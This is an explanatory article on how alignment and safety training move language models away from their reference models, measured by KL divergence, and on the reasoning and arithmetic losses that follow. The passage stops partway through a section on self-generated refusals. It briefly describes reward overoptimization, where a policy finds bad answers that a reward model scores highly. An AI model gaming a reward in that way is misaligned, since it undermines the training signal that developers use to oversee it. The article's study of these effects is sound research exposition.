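# Why a language model can lose reasoning and decision-making ability when alignment training moves it far from its reference model

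## What does it mean for a model to deviate from its reference model?

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This phase is called pretraining, and it gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. In post-training, developers then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and work through hard problems. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make the model behave as people want.

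Alignment training changes probabilities the model learned in pretraining, and it may change some that its designers didn't intend to change. So developers often keep a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalize the model being trained for moving away from it. One argument for the penalty is that a large move can damage abilities the model already had, such as solving a maths problem step by step or choosing sensibly between risky options. Testing that argument first requires deciding which model to measure the change from and in what unit.

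### The training stages and their reference models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a question it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. This stage normally has no reference model. The training loss depends only on the example answers and has no term that grows as the model moves away from the base model.

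In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The literature calls the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, frozen when reinforcement learning begins. Preference optimization trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. In its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the reference is again the policy's starting point, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes.

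The last stage, in recipes that have it, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The use of a reference model varies most at this stage. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), the reference is "often but not necessarily" the base model. Other recipes have no reference. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those whose developers dropped the penalty. Developers can still measure deviation without a penalty. Lambert shows public logs that record the divergence from the starting model in a run that applied reinforcement learning directly to a 7-billion-parameter base model with the penalty set to zero.

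Real pipelines can also repeat and reorder these stages. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe goes through them once, with about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RLVR prompts. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and finally reinforcement learning that mixed both kinds of reward.

Deviation is measured from the reference model, so the choice of reference determines which changes are counted. A developer who reports that RLHF moved a model only slightly usually means slightly from the SFT model, and that figure excludes everything SFT did to the base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes reinforcement learning that started from a GPT-3 already trained for two passes over human demonstrations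 and penalized distance from that model. It reports similar results with the original GPT-3 as the reference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the demonstrations covered only about 13,000 prompts, and the choice of reference could matter more after SFT on a million examples.

The reference model can also change between training rounds. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the SFT model as the reference for the first round and the model produced by that round as the reference for the second. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar scheme and notes that resetting the reference after each round effectively weakens the constraint. A model can therefore move far from its first reference over several rounds, even if it stays close to the current reference in each one.

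### KL divergence

The usual measure of deviation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers y, it is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all the answers. In words, draw answers from P and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

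Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.376 | 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.80) = −0.235 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.104 | 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.15) = +0.208 |
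| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.069 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) = +0.277 |
| Sum | | | about 0.20 nats | about 0.25 nats |

Reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. Forward KL, KL(reference || policy), weights each answer by how often the reference gives it. The two values are close in this example, but they can differ greatly when the policy stops giving an answer. If training moved answer C's remaining 0.05 probability to B, forward KL would become infinite, while reverse KL would rise only to about 0.29. RLHF penalties use reverse KL, which rises sharply when the policy starts giving answers that were improbable under the reference. It rises only slightly when the policy stops giving answers that used to be common, which is a drawback if the concern is lost abilities.

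KL is also not a true distance. Its value depends on the direction, as the table shows, and the KL across two successive steps can exceed the sum of the two. Suppose the base model behind this example gave the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In reverse KL, the SFT model is then 0.27 nats from the base model, and the final policy is 0.20 nats from the SFT model. Only the 0.20 would appear in the RLHF run's log, but the final policy is 0.89 nats from the base model, nearly twice the sum of the two steps.

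Real answers run to hundreds of tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of their log-ratios. An average log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token, too small to notice in any one choice of word, adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A typical answer from the policy is then about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of RLHF to language models. One of its experiments set a target of 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. Interpreting a KL figure therefore requires knowing how long the answers are and whether the figure is per token or per answer.

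Developers can't sum over every possible long answer, so they estimate the value by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log-ratios. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines this practice in detail. An estimate from a single sample can be inaccurate and even have the wrong sign. In the example above, answer A yields +0.47 and answer C yields −1.39, though the true average is 0.20. Developers also average over prompts, normally the training prompts, so a model can stay close to its reference on those while drifting on others that nobody measured.

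KL compares outputs, using only the probabilities that the two models assign. Deviation can also be measured in the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, for example by adding up their squared changes. The two measures can disagree. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections changes many weights but no outputs, while a small change to the right weights can change a near-even choice between two tokens, and with it the rest of the answer. In this literature, "deviation" on its own normally refers to outputs, but some proposed remedies act on the weights, so it is worth checking which measure a paper uses.

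### The regularized objective and the reasons for it

RLHF subtracts the divergence from the reward. If x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy, r the reward and β the KL coefficient, training looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(policy || reference)

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), token-level implementations usually give the reward once, at the end of the answer, but they penalize every token by β times its log-ratio.

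Lambert derives the exact form of the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The trained policy in the three-answer example is this optimum if answer A's reward is 1.16β higher than B's and 1.86β higher than C's. With β at 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, those gaps are about 0.02 and 0.04 on the reward model's scale, so small differences in reward can produce a visible shift. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. DPO inverts the formula to infer a reward from the ratio between policy and reference, so it needs no reward model.

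A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model by penalizing divergence more heavily, but it does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, because otherwise they could not compare the runs.

The oldest reason covered here for the penalty is to preserve what the model has already learned. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small recurrent network to write melodies, first on existing music and then by reinforcement learning with rules of music theory as the reward. It kept a fixed copy of the first network and penalized divergence from it, to stop reinforcement learning "from overwriting the original policy". The rules covered only some properties of a melody, so the network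 had to learn the rest from the data. Ziegler and colleagues similarly asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the KL penalty to preserve coherence and topic.

The other main reason is that the reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data, and an unconstrained policy can find bad answers that score well (reward overoptimization). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says the KL term is meant to keep the policy's outputs varied and near what the reward model has seen. It does not list preserving other abilities as a purpose. Ouyang and colleagues likewise introduced their penalty to limit overoptimization, and separately mixed pretraining text into the updates to counter the loss of abilities. Later papers tend to mention overoptimization and forgetting together, as *A Comedy of Estimators* does in one sentence. But the penalty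 that became standard in RLHF was designed mainly around the reward model, so it would not be surprising if it preserved other abilities imprecisely.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a check on a maths answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model. Lambert gives this as the reason that the penalty for moving away from the reference model now plays a smaller role. When the check is sound, the main remaining reason for the penalty is to preserve the model's existing abilities.

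### Alignment tax, forgetting and three claims about distance

An alignment tax is the loss of ability on other tasks that comes with alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to their own models, whose scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, fell during RLHF. The term refers only to the drop in scores after training, whatever its cause.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. It can happen to any network and with any new task, whether or not the training is meant to align the model. The name suggests that new learning overwrote old. Forgetting is one possible source of an alignment tax. A tax can also appear because the model refuses questions it could answer, or because it answers in a form that the test does not recognize. Lambert warns that formatting alone can lower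 a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

With these terms in hand, the statement that a model loses ability when alignment training moves it far from its reference can mean at least three things:

- **Large deviation sometimes accompanies loss.** A few well-documented models that moved far and got worse are enough to establish this.
- **Distance predicts loss.** Across many training runs, the models that end further away lose more, and the relation is tight enough for a developer to estimate the damage from the distance. Evidence for this has to cover different training methods, since a pattern within one method may only reflect how long each run lasted.
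- **Distance causes loss.** Holding the same model closer, with everything else equal, would have preserved the ability. Correlation cannot establish this, because longer training, narrower data or a worse reward could each increase both the distance and the damage.

The size of a model's KL divergence from its reference does not by itself determine how much ability the model has lost. Suppose training leads a model to open every answer with a stock sentence that had a probability of one in ten thousand under the reference, and the model then continues exactly as the reference would after that sentence. Reverse KL is 9.2 nats, more than Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8, yet the model may have lost no skill. Now suppose instead that on one prompt in a hundred, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes. Reverse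 KL averaged over all prompts is below 0.02 nats, yet the model has lost an ability. Any dependable link between distance and loss must therefore come from what training ordinarily does to models, not from the definition of KL.

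## What abilities have models lost in preference training?

After preference training, models most often get worse at solving arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Some also get worse at reading comprehension and translation. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests usually change by a point or two, and scores on truthfulness tests tend to rise. However, models with nearly the same training can lose very different amounts of ability, and some of the largest reported drops probably reflect how the test questions were presented more than a real loss of ability.

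### Early results and model size

Researchers at Anthropic looked for an alignment tax before RLHF became standard. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) either gave the model a long prompt of exemplary conversations or trained it to act as if the prompt were there. They reported that this mild intervention did not compromise the performance of large models.

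In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied full RLHF to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt had no worked examples (zero-shot) and did about as well as before when it had some (few-shot). The tests mostly covered knowledge and common sense, and none required the model to write out arithmetic step by step.

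OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison for a large commercial model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. But in an average over many exams, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Later studies also tend to find stable multiple-choice scores even where written arithmetic gets worse.

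These two results are the main evidence here that the tax shrinks as models grow, though InstructGPT still regressed on some public tests at 175 billion parameters. Most of the detailed open experiments since then have used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are smaller than the ones Bai and colleagues saw improve, so their results may overstate the losses in larger models.

### Losses as the reward rises

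Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured a model's abilities throughout training, not only before and after. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on chat transcripts, and used the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the baseline for measuring any later loss of ability. Their main training method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model generates several answers to each prompt and trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. This procedure has no penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

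As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer could have reported that alignment improved common sense or reduced it, depending on when they stopped the run. Many published comparisons give scores only from before and after training, and it is usually unclear where on such a curve the later score falls.

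Lin and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the loss of ability, such as penalizing changes to the weights. All of them preserved ability but lowered the reward, and averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off overall. They also ran PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The higher coefficients partly reduced the forgetting. This comes close to testing whether distance from the reference model causes the loss, but a heavier KL penalty also holds down the reward, so the model may have kept its skills because it learned less.

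### Turning the strength of alignment up and down

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose degree of alignment a user can adjust after training. They copied the model's bottom layer, inserted the copy as an adapter that initially changed nothing, and trained only this adapter with DPO. When the finished model runs, it processes each input twice, once with the adapter and once without. Each pass yields a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The model then combines the two sets of scores:

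combined score = λ × (score with the adapter) + (1 − λ) × (score without it)

Setting λ = 0 gives the SFT model, which is the reference here, and λ = 1 gives the DPO-trained model. Values in between blend the two. Setting λ = 2 doubles the change that alignment made to each score, which extrapolates beyond what training produced.

The authors tested two models at five settings, without giving them worked examples. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

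| λ | Qwen2.5-7B GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 71.39 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 59.78 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 70.80 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 59.80 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 70.37 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 59.91 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 70.03 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 60.04 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 69.31 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 60.01 | 61.07 |

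Qwen's arithmetic score on GSM8K fell by nearly 17 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, and more than half of that drop had occurred by λ = 1, where there is no extrapolation. Its MMLU score fell by only two points. Llama's GSM8K score improved up to λ = 1 and dropped below its starting level only at λ = 2, by about two points. Both models were trained on the same public chat and preference datasets. Qwen may have lost more partly because it started 25 points higher on GSM8K and had more to lose.

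λ is a multiple of whatever change training made, not a measured KL distance. In theory, if the aligned model were the exact optimum for a KL coefficient β, setting λ would give the optimum for β/λ. Real training does not reach that optimum exactly, and the result holds for whole answers, while the adapter method applies it one token at a time as an approximation. Even without these problems, the same λ could mean different distances in different models, because training can change one model much more than another.

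In the three-answer example from the previous section, the formula gives a reverse KL of about 0.06 nats at λ = 0.5, 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.47 at λ = 2. So for a given model, a larger λ means a greater distance from the reference model, but the distance isn't proportional to λ. We can't use λ to determine whether Qwen moved further than Llama, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure KL for either model. Llama may have lost less because its arithmetic was more robust or because DPO had moved it less.

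The same experiments suggest that the way training changes a model also matters. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.01 to 5.58 as λ rose to 2, while its first-turn score improved. In one case, the model solved a logic puzzle about cars parked in a row. When asked next to list the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and wrote about which colours are popular. It gave the right list once the request mentioned the passage. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn dialogues.

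But they also applied λ = 2 to a version of Qwen in which DPO had trained all the weights, starting from the same SFT model. This had the opposite effect, raising the second-turn score to 8.28. The GSM8K results in the table come only from the adapter version, so some of Qwen's arithmetic loss may be specific to the adapter.

### The same tests across nine methods

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a preference optimization method that needs no reference model, and compared it with eight others on a standard set of benchmarks. They did this from four starting points. In the two "Base" settings they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B themselves on public chat data. In the two "Instruct" settings they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released, whose earlier training is mostly undisclosed. These are the GSM8K scores:

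| Method | Reference model in the loss | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.13 | 46.32 | 40.49 | 68.69 |
| DPO | yes | 21.76 | 38.67 | 40.33 | 49.81 |
| R-DPO | yes | 18.12 | 39.27 | 37.00 | 43.90 |
| IPO | yes | 27.14 | 22.67 | 39.42 | 58.23 |
| KTO | yes | 38.51 | 38.97 | 38.82 | 57.01 |
| SimPO | no | 22.21 | 31.54 | 35.25 | 50.72 |
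| RRHF | no | 4.78 | 44.28 | 37.76 | 66.11 |
| SLiC-HF | no | 33.74 | 48.82 | 39.65 | 66.57 |
| CPO | no | 33.06 | 46.93 | 38.74 | 67.40 |
| ORPO | no | 42.15 | 50.04 | 36.85 | 64.59 |

Arithmetic scores fell in 29 of the 36 combinations, including all 18 in the Instruct settings. The paper describes ORPO as the exception and attributes this to the imitation term in its loss, which keeps training the model on the preferred answers. The paper's table supports this less strongly, because ORPO lost about four points in each Instruct setting, and RRHF, which also has an imitation term, produced the lowest score of all.

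Knowledge hardly changed by comparison. MMLU fell by at most 2.7 points in any of the 36 combinations. TruthfulQA rose in 33 of them, by up to 16 points, and scores on grade-school science questions and everyday reasoning mostly rose too. SimPO on Llama-3-Base gained 14 points on TruthfulQA and lost 15 on GSM8K, but its average over six benchmarks rose by one point, so the average alone does not show the loss.

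Having a reference model in the loss function did not protect arithmetic ability. In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, all four methods with a reference lost between 10 and 25 points on arithmetic, while four of the five without one lost about four points or less. The drop probably depended more on how much each method changed the model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges chat answers, the starting model had a win rate of 26.0% after a correction for length. The four methods with the small arithmetic losses raised it to at most 31.3%, while the other five raised it to between 33.1% and 44.7%.

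This fits the idea that bigger changes do more damage, but win rate is only a rough proxy for distance from the reference model, and the pattern is weaker in other settings. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, DPO raised the win rate from 17.1% to 26.8%, while the arithmetic score fell by less than a fifth of a point. Meng and colleagues say it is hard to find a pattern in these scores. They suggest that the drop in arithmetic may come from, among other things, the choice of training data, the training settings, or a mismatch between the chat format the models had learned and the test format.

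### Base models against tuned models, and the prompt-format objection

Format may explain much of the most dramatic recent result. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared released chat models, some as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, with their base models. On zero-shot GSM8K, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points below its base version, but the gap shrank to 3.86 points with eight worked examples in the prompt.

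| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Eight examples are very unlikely to have retaught a 70-billion-parameter model arithmetic that it had lost. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B also scored 17 points higher than the tuned Kimi-K2, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Kimi is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic. Something in the zero-shot set-up probably kept the larger tuned models' scores below their actual ability.

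Munjal and colleagues tested the base and tuned models differently. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. For the base models, they forced a different first token in each attempt, which gives varied solutions. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to always taking the most probable token, so many of the 20 attempts were probably near-copies of one another. The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data format (JSON), while the base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted the answer. The researchers acknowledge the difference in sampling and make no causal claim about tuning.

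The size of the measured loss also depends on the grader. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version under one automatic grader and 0.8 points below it under another. The researchers inspected individual cases and found that both graders had rejected a bare "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets with typesetting code around it.

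Some tuned models beat their base versions even in a comparison that favoured base models. In four of the eight pairs, the tuned model scored higher on GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt. On Math-500, tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 29.0 to 67.2. Bai and colleagues and OpenAI had also found that tuned models can match or beat their base versions. In this comparison, however, the small models gained most, which is the opposite of the size effect in the earlier findings.

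But examples did not always close the gap. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, one worked example widened Llama3-70B's deficit from 6.78 points to 19.10, and Kimi-K2's from 6.11 to 14.61. An unfamiliar format is harder to accept as the explanation here. The sampling difference remains, though, and it may matter more on this test. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen base model got 93% of the diagnosis questions right within its 20 attempts, against 68% for the tuned Kimi-K2. Qwen's lead seems more likely to come from making 20 varied guesses than from knowing more medicine.

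Another problem with comparing a base model to a released chat model is that the comparison covers everything the developer did in between, including SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning on maths problems. A gain in one stage may hide a loss in another, and a difference at the end does not show which stage caused it. Lin et al., Zhu et al. and Meng et al. avoid this by using the model that entered preference training as the baseline.

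The format objection still partly applies to these results. Zhu and colleagues tested GSM8K zero-shot, and Meng and colleagues suspected a mismatch of chat formats. But a broken format should usually cause a sudden drop, and Qwen's scores in the λ experiment fell by three to five points at each step. Testing every checkpoint under several prompts and graders could separate the explanations. A loss that appears under only one prompt would be a loss of reliability and not of the underlying skill, though it can still matter to a user who writes that way.

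### Behaviour that changes while accuracy holds

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, studied behaviour that standard ability tests leave out. In a first stage that used imitation rather than preference training, Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples to write short, plain Korean answers without lists. Median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also became less likely to volunteer required warnings when it discussed investments, such as that the customer could lose the principal. The rate fell from 27.6% to 6.1% by the stricter of two automatic detectors.

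Most of this apparently serious loss of judgement accompanied shorter answers. When Han instructed both models to write answers of the same length, the gap of about 22 points shrank to between 3 and 5 points for longer answers, and Han could not distinguish it from zero for short ones. Han therefore describes a change in what the model says unprompted and does not claim that it lost the ability to give the warnings. Han also discloses that the stored records are not enough to confirm which version of the model produced the answers in the main comparison, which weakens the evidence.

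The other test asked questions about social groups that the given text didn't answer, so the correct response was to say that the text didn't provide an answer. After style training, the model answered slightly more of these questions than before. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points across three runs and was statistically significant in only one. When trained on the same prompts with the original long answers as targets, the model answered fewer of them than before. On questions that the text did answer, accuracy rose from 88.20% before style training to 89.82% after.

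In a later stage, Han used preference training (DPO with 2,757 pairs) to make the model more careful on such questions, and it declined 92.8% of the unanswerable ones, up from 80.1%. But on unrelated prompts, the share of answers containing stray non-Korean text rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, almost entirely because of Chinese fragments. The next training stage lowered it to 6.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 88.57%, so a benchmark score would not have revealed the problem. Of 416 answers from this model that the scoring program discarded as unreadable, 146 named an option.

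### How far these models had moved

Few of these experiments measured how far the model had moved from its reference model. Lin and colleagues tracked ability against reward and varied the weight on the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues varied λ. Munjal and colleagues compared pairs of models without measuring the divergence between them, and Han described the change through surface features such as length and the use of lists. We can reasonably assume that the more heavily trained model had moved further in each case, but the results don't show how many nats of divergence accompanied a given drop in score.

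Meng and colleagues measured KL for DPO and SimPO at several values of β in the Mistral-Base setting. They computed it on the preferred answers in held-out data, so it is not the reverse KL used as a penalty in RLHF. SimPO's divergence stayed fairly small even though its loss does not use the reference model. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to a low learning rate and varied data. A lower β let both methods move further from the reference and improved their chat win rates. But the benchmark table has only one GSM8K score per method in each setting, so it does not show whether a DPO run that stayed closer to the reference would have kept more of its arithmetic ability.

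## How does safety training affect models that reason step by step?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made this kind of model popular. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most reasoning models have the same structure as earlier chat models. Developers usually train a finished chat model further, either by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or by imitation of long worked solutions.

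This further training often weakens the chat model's refusals, so developers follow it with safety training. That can damage the reasoning ability the model has just gained.

### The original safety tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that all come from the same Qwen chat model: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B) and LIMO-32B. They updated all of each model's weights over five passes through 1,000 safety examples. This was SFT, so no KL penalty kept the models near their starting point.

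One experiment compared two safety datasets that pair harmful questions with refusals. DirectRefusal puts the same short piece of "thinking" before every refusal, while SafeChain puts a long chain of reasoning about the request there. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and neither included harmless questions.

To measure reasoning, they used competition mathematics (AIME24), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions to which the model gave an answer that an automatic classifier judged harmful. They ran all three reasoning tests on s1.1-32B but report only GPQA for the other two models:

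| Stage | s1.1-32B GPQA | s1.1-32B harmful | DeepSeek-32B GPQA | DeepSeek-32B harmful | LIMO-32B GPQA | LIMO-32B harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.40 | 16.70 | 40.40 | 16.70 | 40.40 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model | 58.59 | 60.40 | 55.56 | 50.70 | 49.49 | 29.50 |
| After DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 0.80 | 40.40 | 6.30 | 34.85 | 1.20 |
| After SafeChain | 51.52 | 30.80 | 54.55 | 42.10 | 41.41 | 30.50 |

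DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by 15.16 points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 points for LIMO-32B. Afterward, DeepSeek-32B scored exactly the same as the chat model, and LIMO-32B and s1.1-32B scored lower. The average for s1.1-32B over all three tests fell from 63.40 to 32.49, below the chat model's 40.76, so it lost more than reasoning training had added.

SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average reasoning score by 7.09 points and its harmful score by 29.6, while DirectRefusal lowered them by 30.91 and 59.6. For each 10-point cut in the harmful score, the reasoning score therefore fell by about 2.4 points with SafeChain and 5.2 with DirectRefusal. But the SafeChain version still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions, nearly twice the chat model's rate.

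Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their own results fits this poorly. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points and raised its harmful score by a point. The model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, so something other than improved safety must have caused the loss.

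Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's score by only 1.01 points, or two questions on a 198-question test. Another DeepSeek reasoning model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. However, DeepSeek-32B also became only slightly safer, so its score may have fallen less because the training changed the model less.

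### Safety itself or unfamiliar text

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, derived a formula that separates these two explanations. Suppose a filter classifies every possible answer to a prompt as safe or unsafe, and let α be the probability that the reference model's answer is already safe. Let r be any distribution that contains only safe answers. Then

KL(r || reference) = −ln α + KL(r || reference's own safe answers)

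where "reference's own safe answers" means the reference distribution with the unsafe answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. The term −ln α is the deviation that safety itself requires. It comes to 0.69 nats if half the model's answers are already safe, and 3.0 nats if only one in twenty is. The remaining KL is the extra deviation from learning to refuse in someone else's words. It is zero if the model keeps its own safe answers in their original proportions. Lee and colleagues warn that a small KL does not guarantee that abilities survive.

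Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove the extra part by rewriting the data. They gave the target model each example's reasoning and asked it to express that reasoning in its own words, then did the same with the final answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then trained s1.1-7B on either the original or the rewritten examples, with identical settings. Reasoning here is an average over four tests, and safety is the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts:

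| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | | 38.3 | |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy but lowered safety by about 3 points. With s1.1-32B, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered a similar average from 68.4 to 47.0, and rewriting raised it to 60.1. The 5,000-token limit on test answers probably cut off some long chains of reasoning, so the absolute scores are less reliable. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, an ordinary Qwen chat model scored twice as high as s1.1-7B.

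Both versions of the data taught the model to refuse the same requests, so refusing can't by itself explain a 39-point fall. But some of the benefit of rewriting may come from breaking up a rigid template, as well as from making the text more familiar to the model. DirectRefusal repeats one piece of thinking throughout and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step pattern, so paraphrasing would have made both more varied. STAR-1 already contained longer deliberation about each request, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost points.

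Xie and colleagues also checked whether reasoning accuracy fell further when training changed the model more. They measured the change by comparing each trained model's answers to MATH500 problems with the original model's answers, in both wording and meaning, rather than by using KL. As they increased the number of unmodified DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the answers became less similar to the original ones and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Replacing all 600 examples with rewritten ones made the answers more similar again and raised accuracy by 37 points.

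This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but the measure of change partly reflects the loss it is supposed to explain. A model that gets a maths problem wrong or refuses to answer it will write something unlike the original solution. Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap in wording to stock refusal phrases that the trained models kept repeating.

### Training on the model's own refusals

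Lee and colleagues trained the model only on reasoning and answers it had written itself. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, let the model write its reasoning and refusal, and used a classifier to discard unsafe answers. They then added the model's answers to harmless prompts and fine-tuned it on the whole set, with the instruction removed.

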